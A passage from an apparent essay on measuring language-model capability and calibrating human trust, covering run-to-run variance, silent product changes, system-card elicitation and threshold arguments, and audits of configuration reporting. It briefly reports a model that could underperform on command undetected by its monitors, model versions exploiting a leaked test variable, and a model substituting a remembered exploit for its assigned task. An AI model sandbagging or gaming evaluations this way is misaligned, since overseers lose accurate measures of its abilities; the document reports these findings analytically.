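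Downloadable models also show large gains that perplexity doesn't measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. The reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to commercial models whose weights are secret.

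One could reply that perplexity measures latent ability and reinforcement learning mostly elicits it, so GPT-4o and o3 are about equally capable underneath. The large gains that Morris and colleagues got by training 13 parameters make this somewhat plausible. But Harding and Sharadin would count the two as different models because their weights differ, and a user can't turn GPT-4o into o3 with a prompt or setting. Perplexity is also an average over a whole body of text, so the lawyer can't use it to find out whether a model is better at notice periods or at deposits.

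## Variation from run to run and from version to version

A model's results vary even when the harness, prompt and budget stay the same. If the lawyer asks the same question about a lease twice in the same chat window, the model may get it right the first time and wrong the second. In Liu and Han's tests on hard programming tasks, rerunning a model changed the outcome of 13% of tasks.

Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still differ because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling at once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of zero for every model that supported it and still found that agents often solved a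 task on one run and failed it on another.

### Once, usually or always

"The model can do this task" might therefore mean that it succeeds at least once in several tries, that it usually succeeds, or that it succeeds every time. Pass@k measures the first and pass^k the last. A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. (Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success, so one success in five would not satisfy it.)

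A benchmark averages over many tasks. If the model succeeds at task *t* with probability $p_t$ and there are *T* tasks, the three statistics for *k* independent tries are

$$\text{best case}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{consistent}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

The average doesn't determine the other two. Here are two imaginary models that both average 80%:

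| Model | At least once in five tries | Average | All five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 80% | 33% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Trying again after a failure makes sense with the first model but wastes time with the second, where it is more useful to learn which tasks not to give it. Most leaderboards report only the average, so users can't tell from them which of these models they have.

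### Capability calibration

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, apply a similar distinction to confidence estimates. Researchers usually check an estimate against whether a single answer is correct, which Yang and colleagues call response calibration. They propose checking it instead against the model's expected accuracy on the question, which they call capability calibration. Expected accuracy is the same quantity as *p*(task, model, configuration), the share of correct answers the model would give if asked the same question endlessly. They estimate it by asking 100 times.

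They measure error by squaring the difference between the estimate and its target. For an estimate *s* and an expected accuracy $\mu$, the two kinds of error are related by

$$\underbrace{(s-\mu)^2}_{\text{capability error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\text{correct})^2\big]}_{\text{average response error}}-\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{randomness of the answers}},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the estimate is 80%, the capability error is zero. The average response error is 0.16, all of it due to the randomness of the answers. Judged by one answer at a time, a perfect estimate of the model's ability looks flawed.

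Yang and colleagues found that estimates of a model's expected accuracy help predict how much it will gain from repeated tries. They tested two predictors of whether Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, would solve a math problem at least once in 64 tries. The first used whether a single sampled answer was correct. The second was a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate expected accuracy from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model will fail all 64 times, and the first predictor had a root-mean-square error of about 39 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the probe.

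Expected accuracy also helps in deciding how to divide a limited number of tries among many questions. Extra tries help most on questions the model sometimes gets right, because one try is enough when it is nearly certain to succeed, and more tries are wasted when it has almost no chance. With gpt-oss-20b, using either the probe or the model's stated confidence to allocate tries gave better results than dividing them equally.

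A chatbot could in principle show users such an estimate before it answers. The model's own stated confidence was a good estimate for gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-8B's did worse than random numbers on three of seven test sets. A probe needs access to the model's internals. Yang and colleagues also tested only three fairly small models, on questions with known answers.

How much a user should trust an answer depends on whether they have seen it yet. Before the lawyer asks a question that the model gets right in 80 of 100 tries, they should expect an 80% chance of a right answer. Once they have the answer, they need to judge whether that particular answer is right, and they may have new evidence. If it cites a clause that isn't in the lease, they should trust it much less, though their expectation for the next try may hardly need to change. If nothing in the answer helps them judge it, 80% is still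 their best estimate.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether inconsistency disappears on easy questions, using 544 that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

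The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict score, which counts a family of question variations only if the model gets every variation right on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. On the lenient score, which requires only one success in four tries, all five scored 100%, so they evidently could answer the questions, but not every time. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

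The fall to 85.8% comes from both repetition and variation, and the strict score can't separate their effects. The fall is also smaller than independent errors would produce. If each question is asked four times, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. At 97% accuracy per answer, with independent errors, it would pass only 61% of families. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular families, which makes the best models somewhat more like the second imaginary model in the table than the first.

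These scores probably understate how well models handle ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, and mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. Someone who never gives a model images could reasonably expect more consistency than the overall figure suggests.

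### Agents over two years of releases

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two agent tests. One was GAIA, the set of questions for a general assistant that Starace also used. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. For each task they calculated the share of runs that succeeded, $\hat p_t$, and defined outcome consistency as

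$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This separates consistency from accuracy, so an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0. Even so, consistency was low for every model.

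Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability by combining consistency with robustness to small changes in the task and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while task accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and don't always use the same one.

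Recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than earlier models' did, especially for Claude. But if a model reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them, its confidence is accurate but doesn't help users decide which results to check. On GAIA, models hadn't become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and a few of the newest were worse.

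The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with one harness. It covers only 26 tasks on τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. A different harness might make the same models more consistent, as happened with Kimi in *Beyond Final Scores*.

### Changes behind an unchanged product name

Developers change their products, often without changing the name that users see. They may update the model, alter the harness or send different questions to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, for example, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

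If a router sends a share *r* of questions to the slower model, the product's average score is

$$\text{score}=r\,p_{\text{slow}}+(1-r)\,p_{\text{fast}}.$$

Suppose the slower model answers 90% of the lawyer's questions correctly and the fast one 70%. If the router sends half the questions to each at random, the product scores 80%. If the company cuts the slower model's share to a quarter to save money, the score falls to 75%, although neither model has changed. A good router would send the hard questions to the slower model, so the score would fall less. The lawyer's trust would have to follow such changes to have what Lee and See call temporal specificity, but the lawyer may have no way of seeing them.

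Performance can also change by accident. From early August to early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic announced on September 12, more than a month after the trouble began, that it had found the causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

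Faults like these can seriously affect some users while barely changing the average. Even if the misrouted requests had been 20 points less likely to succeed, the average success rate for that hour would have fallen by only about 3 points.

A case from spring 2026 involved deliberate changes as well as a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in its products:

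| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It notified users in the product and later added reminders that they could switch back, but most kept the new default.

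The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software kept deleting it on every turn after that, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness had done much the same thing to GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people using the same version of Claude Code could therefore have had quite different systems if only one of them had left a session idle for more than an hour.

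The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in its final reply unless the task required more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing the instructions one line at a time, and found that this line had lowered both Opus models' scores on one test by 3%.

Programmers who used the same models through Anthropic's API noticed none of this, because the changes were all in the software around the models. A test run through the API would therefore have missed all three problems, and a Claude Code user who kept trusting the product as much as they had in February would have trusted it too much. Someone can still maintain that the model's own capability never changed, but on this evidence that user's trust is better calibrated against the model together with its harness, provided the score is dated.

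Users can't easily detect such changes themselves, because results also vary from run to run. Suppose an update lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a user would need about 2,900 tasks from before the update and as many from after it. At first, even Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems.

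### When errors are cheap and when they are costly

If errors do little harm and are easy to recognize, a user can reasonably judge a model by its best run. When a model succeeds 80% of the time, a programmer with good automatic tests can rerun it until the code passes, and five tries will almost always be enough.

The lawyer has no such test. They could ask five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 94% of the time if each try were independently right 80% of the time. But if the model misreads the same clause on every try, the majority will be wrong too. Someone who can't recognize a correct answer shouldn't count on the best case, even if trying again is easy.

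For a single answer, the relevant figure is the average on questions of that kind, even when an error would be expensive. Higher stakes change how good the average has to be. If a right answer gains the user *G* and a wrong one loses them *L*, acting on the answer without checking it is worthwhile only when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, 50% accuracy is enough to justify acting on an answer unchecked. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model must be right more than 90% of the time. A lawyer who correctly expects 80% accuracy is calibrated in both cases, but should act on the answer unchecked only in the first.

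Consistent success is the right measure when one failure spoils a whole series of steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently, will complete 23 steps in a row slightly less than half the time. A person who reviews each step can greatly reduce this risk by stopping errors before they spread. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work alone.

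None of these statistics measures how bad a failure is. On τ-bench, a polite refusal to help and a refund of the wrong amount could each count as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules, and that severe breaches were rare in the newest models. They leave severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

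Personal experience is a poor guide to failures that rare. After 20 correct answers in a row, a user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row, or about six weeks at ten questions per working day. A Claude Code user who started counting on March 4, 2026, and kept the default settings would have finished in mid-April, and could have used as many as four different setups under the same name by then.

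## What model cards claim about capability

Users can't run hundreds of trials after every update, so they mostly depend on what developers publish. This is usually a model card, or system card, which reports a model's tests, limits and intended uses. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), partly to help practitioners judge how well a model would work for a particular purpose. They suggested nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes. One lists the intended users and uses, as well as uses that people might confuse with the intended ones. Another breaks down the results by each factor the developer has identified, and by combinations of factors.

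Results broken down like this would help readers trust a model more where it works better, which Lee and See call functional specificity. But the two original example cards were for a smile detector and a toxic-text detector. A developer can list most of the conditions that matter for a smile detector, whereas the conditions for a language model include every prompt and harness that people might use.

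*EvalCards* (2025) criticizes the original template for predating general-purpose models and having no dedicated place for safety tests. It also criticizes FactSheets, a rival format that documents a whole AI service, because a service may combine several models. That is a drawback for someone comparing models, but the lawyer uses models only through a service, so a FactSheet is closer to what they need.

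### Scores in a stated configuration

Today's system cards are largely safety documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, describes its purpose as giving essential information, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Such cards can make three kinds of claims, which need different evidence: a score in a stated configuration, a lower bound on what the model can do, and a judgment that the model remains below a danger threshold.

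OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes all of them. Its configurations differ from test to test:

| Test | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser-engine flaws into attacks | five attempts per flaw, with credit for anything achieved in any of them | 100% |
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code | best of four attempts | 99.2% |
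| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package | Python, web search and 5,000 labeled examples | rank correlation of 0.528 |
| Attacking a widely used browser | Codex at "Ultra" reasoning effort, web access, up to 64 subagents | working attack after 41 hours |

Each row is a clear claim about one setup, but the number of attempts, the tools and the harness differ from row to row, so together the rows don't describe any system that a customer could use. A profile assembled from them would be a profile of best results, like the one Harding and Sharadin's definition produces.

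The configuration often disappears when a score leaves the card. In its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's opening paragraph gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, with no configuration for any of them. (The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the provider adapter, not the standard harness.)

Developers also make mistakes about configurations. OpenAI published its card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". So a tester can't assume that the highest settings will produce a model's best score.

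### What one success establishes

A success shows that a model can do at least that much in at least one configuration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This is strong evidence of what is possible, but a mathematician can't infer from it how often a similar project would succeed. A model can fail often at tasks it has solved before. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of ten long hacking challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

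Lower bounds are enough to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Part of the evidence was the browser attack in the table. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas. The model took 29 hours to develop its first working attack, which succeeded only on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, the model had adapted the attack to the official release.

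In Irregular's tests, no attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI used different targets and a different setup, so the two results don't contradict each other. But someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded that the model couldn't break into well-protected systems.

A success can overstate a model's capability if the model remembered the answer. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI thinks such knowledge may have inflated the 100% score, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

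### Arguing that a model is below a threshold

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer needs an upper bound. Write *S* for the configurations that testers have tried and *C* for all those that someone might build. Then

$$\max_{c\,\in\,S}p(t,m,c)\;\le\;\max_{c\,\in\,C}p(t,m,c).$$

Testers measure only the performance they manage to elicit from a model. Even if that performance is below a capability threshold, the most the model can do could be above it, so developers have to argue indirectly for an upper bound.

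OpenAI begins by adjusting for refusals. It trains its models not to answer some questions about biology, so a low score may reflect unwillingness. On the four tests for its "High" level, which concerns help for novices making known biological threats, it also reports the score that GPT-6 Astra would get if every refusal counted as a correct answer:

| Test | Score | Counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
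|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the outcome only for hands-on lab knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Scoring this test the same way would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A user who asked all 60 questions would get right answers to 63% of them. Harding and Sharadin measure how often a model succeeds when it tries, which would be close to 86% here.

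OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but the adjustment accounts only for refusals. A better harness might raise the 45.4% score on published protocols above its threshold. That possibility did not affect OpenAI's decision, because the other three adjusted scores already exceeded their thresholds and OpenAI treated the model as High capability as a precaution.

A model at the next level up, Critical, could help an expert create a dangerous new biological threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had not reached this level. It based this judgment on four tests of predicting laboratory results, and also ran three of them on a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. None of the scores reached its threshold. The helpful-only version scored higher on two of those three tests and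 lower on the other, so removing refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score.

These tests are easier than the dangerous task. In one, the model receives measurements for about half of the single changes to a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI argues that this is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does it badly probably can't do the harder task either. This is a better argument than listing failures, because it doesn't require testers to try every way of doing the dangerous task.

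But the argument works only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. OpenAI is retiring an older test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Exactly one candidate was correct each time, but OpenAI had not told the model this. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". If the prompt had included this fact, even a model choosing at random could presumably have scored about 20%.

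The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI calls setting most of them "difficult" and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Testers might therefore have missed it if the model had underperformed on the biology tests, though the finding doesn't show that it did.

Anthropic sometimes supports its risk judgments by comparing a new model with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows no new concerning properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise says that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier. If a stronger model is already on sale, releasing a weaker one probably adds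 little danger. However, any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

Google sets an alert threshold below the capability level it considers critical. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google has since added "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model becomes critical, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. This margin doesn't prove an upper bound on capability either, but it allows for capabilities that testers failed to elicit. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, and Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" in its risk report on Gemini 3 Pro.

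Outside testers can widen the search for a model's capabilities, but they usually have little time. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted a final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. People who want to misuse the model can keep searching for as long as it is available.

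These judgments combine test scores with expert opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Readers also need to know which tests a judgment depends on. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of system cards from four companies, warns that readers may get a summary of the company's judgment that they can only partly trace to measurements. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps a little by separating the tests used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments".

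### Best-case scores and ordinary users

Developers have good reasons to look for a model's best performance when they assess risk. OpenAI notes that refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is, and it switched off its production filters for SecureBio's tests to elicit as much capability as possible. Someone trying to misuse a model will also look for the configuration that works best. Underestimating a dangerous ability is also worse than overestimating it, because the developer may release the model with too few safeguards rather than add some it didn't need.

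A harness that discards a model's reasoning can make the model look less capable than customers will find it. OpenAI made this argument about ARC-AGI-3, and it also applies to ordinary capability tests. Developers also benefit commercially from high scores, which is a reason to check the configuration they used but doesn't make the other reasons for choosing it wrong.

A biologist who reads that GPT-6 Astra scored 90% on hands-on lab knowledge and expects nine useful answers out of ten will overtrust it, because the model refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than a quarter of the questions. The product may refuse more often, since OpenAI adds filters to it.

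Safeguards can also turn one model into two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A score for Mythos on one of those tasks is useful for assessing risk but would mislead someone who uses Fable. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant without the system-level filters rarely refused requests for help evading checks on DNA orders, while a later variant refused all of them.

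Some figures in system cards would instead lead users to trust a model too little. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Someone who overlooked the warning would expect far more failures than they will probably see.

Danger ratings are even less useful for everyday trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and differ only on AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes adapting safeguards to "each model's capability profile", which seems to mean how capable each model is in a few dangerous fields. The lawyer can't learn from such a profile whether Astra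 or Sol understands leases.

### The *Frontier Lag* audit

Academic papers often have the opposite problem, because they test older models in weak configurations. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a DeepSeek model to read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law or coding. The full text was available for 4,766 of these, and the model also extracted their test configurations. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the results.

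For each paper, the audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap was about 4 points larger for each later year of publication.

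The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so this lower figure may not apply to the other papers. The audit is better evidence that papers lag behind the frontier than of any particular gap.

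Its results on missing configurations don't depend on that assumption:

| Detail | Share of full-text papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every configuration detail that applied | 1.2% |

The share of papers that reported every applicable detail rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3.0% in 2026. Reporting is also incomplete in leading journals. The audit cites a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

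Abstracts often omit whatever details the methods section reports. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. They imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could undertrust a much better system. If the same doctor reads a launch announcement the next day, they may overtrust that system.

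The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong or that newer models would have reversed them. It also compares the tested models with the best model on the market, which isn't necessarily the one people use. If most patients have a free chatbot that runs an older model, a test of that model may be a better guide to how much they should trust it than a test of the best model. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the comparison with affordable models but lacked the historical prices.

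### Rules on elicitation and disclosure

Requirements to test a model well are separate from requirements to publish how it was tested. The EU's Code of Practice covers testing by requiring elicitation that suits both misusers and expected customers. If developers published a score for each group, along with the configuration used, a customer could ignore the score for misusers and use the one for customers. If developers publish only the best score, customers can't tell which group it applies to.

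At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google voluntarily committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, according to Fortune (2025). Google could keep that promise without stating the harness or the number of attempts. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card, though Google said one was coming. *Frontier Lag* cites a drop from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, over the index's past two releases.

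Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for research papers, called VERSIO-AI, which they want journals and funders to enforce. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could report these in about two sentences. The harness isn't a core item, although authors are supposed to add other details where relevant. A paper that reported only the core items could therefore have given either of Claude Opus 4.5's very different scores on CORE-Bench, and readers wouldn't have known from it that the harness mattered.

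## Measuring overtrust and undertrust without a single reference score

Most researchers studying calibrated trust didn't have to find a reference score, because they set it themselves. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers about people using decision aids, robots, self-driving cars and other automation. In most of these studies, the researchers controlled how well the system worked, usually by choosing how often it would be right. One study gave different groups an aid that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The survey's last search was in November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

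Nobody can set a chatbot's accuracy this way without scripting its answers. A researcher has to choose among several possible reference scores instead.

### Ways to compare trust with performance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The most common one for AI has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two separate scales better than one. A person can therefore score high on both trust and distrust, which a single average would hide.

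Even on a good questionnaire, a trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. Many of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed got around this by checking only whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Others looked for a correlation between trust and reliability. Neither test can detect overtrust. Suppose four systems are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and people expect them to be right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. The correlation is 1, but people overtrust all four systems, by 5 to 20 percentage points.

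In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) try to identify overtrust from a questionnaire alone. They surveyed 938 people who had watched a short video about facial recognition, used either by the police or for payments. Each person rated nine statements from 1 to 5. An average of 2.30 or less counts as undertrust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust. The cut-offs are based on how people described their own trust and on the assumption that complete trust is probably too much. They don't take the system's performance into account, so they can't identify overtrust. An average of 3.7 would count as overtrust whether the system is right 99% of the time or 60% of the time. Beltrão and colleagues say that the ranges aren't normative and need interpreting in context. The ranges may still be useful for deciding whom to ask further questions.

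A more direct method is to ask people what percentage of the time they expect a system to be right and compare that with how often it is. Researchers can also watch what people do. In one experiment from the survey, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or hand the images to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could work out the ideal number of images to hand over and treat a higher number as overtrust. But this measures reliance, which can differ from trust, since a participant might hand over too many images to save effort without thinking the aid was especially accurate.

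### A formula that starts from a benchmark score

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates, while someone is using it, whether they trust it too much or too little. At each step *t* it calculates

$$\Delta_t=H_t-M_t,$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the user's trust and $M_t$ is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If the gap is larger than a threshold, the user overtrusts the system. If it is equally far below zero, they undertrust it. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. $H_t$ starts from a questionnaire and then depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer. $M_t$ starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, and changes when a researcher behind the scenes records something good or bad about the system.

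All 15 participants started out undertrusting. They had said they were fairly inclined to trust the chatbot (5.0 out of 7 on average), but their initial trust estimates ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, far below 0.925. Even with the most lenient threshold, a participant would have needed to average about 6.1 out of 7 on the questionnaire to count as calibrated. If $M_t$ had started at 0.65, the average participant, at 0.658, would have counted as calibrated from the beginning.

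Ding and colleagues recognize the problem and write that the system reported a state "it had itself imposed". They object that a benchmark measures general capability instead of capability at the task at hand. A benchmark score is also a single number, so if a user finds the chatbot's reasoning sound but its sources weak, the system can't lower one part of the estimate and keep the other. They want the next version to start from evidence about the relevant kind of task, or to report no calibration state until it has enough evidence.

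The logs show other ways in which the reference score can determine the calibration result. In one legal session, the researcher planted a flaw in an answer, which lowered $M_t$ from 0.925 to 0.730. The gap shrank from −0.267 to −0.072 before the participant had rated the flawed answer, so the formula recorded a large improvement in calibration that the participant did nothing to cause. Some participants also wrote malformed prompts, and the resulting bad answers counted against the system. Counting them this way is a mistake if capability is fixed in the model, but reasonable if capability depends on the user. The study had 15 participants and its trustworthiness estimate rests on researchers' judgments, so it is better evidence about how such a formula behaves than about how far people trust chatbots.

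### One user, three verdicts

The medical trial gives a starker example, because it produced three success rates for the same models. Imagine a user who says that these chatbots identify a relevant condition 60% of the time. Ding and colleagues' subtraction gives the following results, in percentage points:

| Reference | Score | Trust minus reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.9% | −35 | undertrust |
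| The model, in conversation with participants | about 69% | −9 | undertrust |
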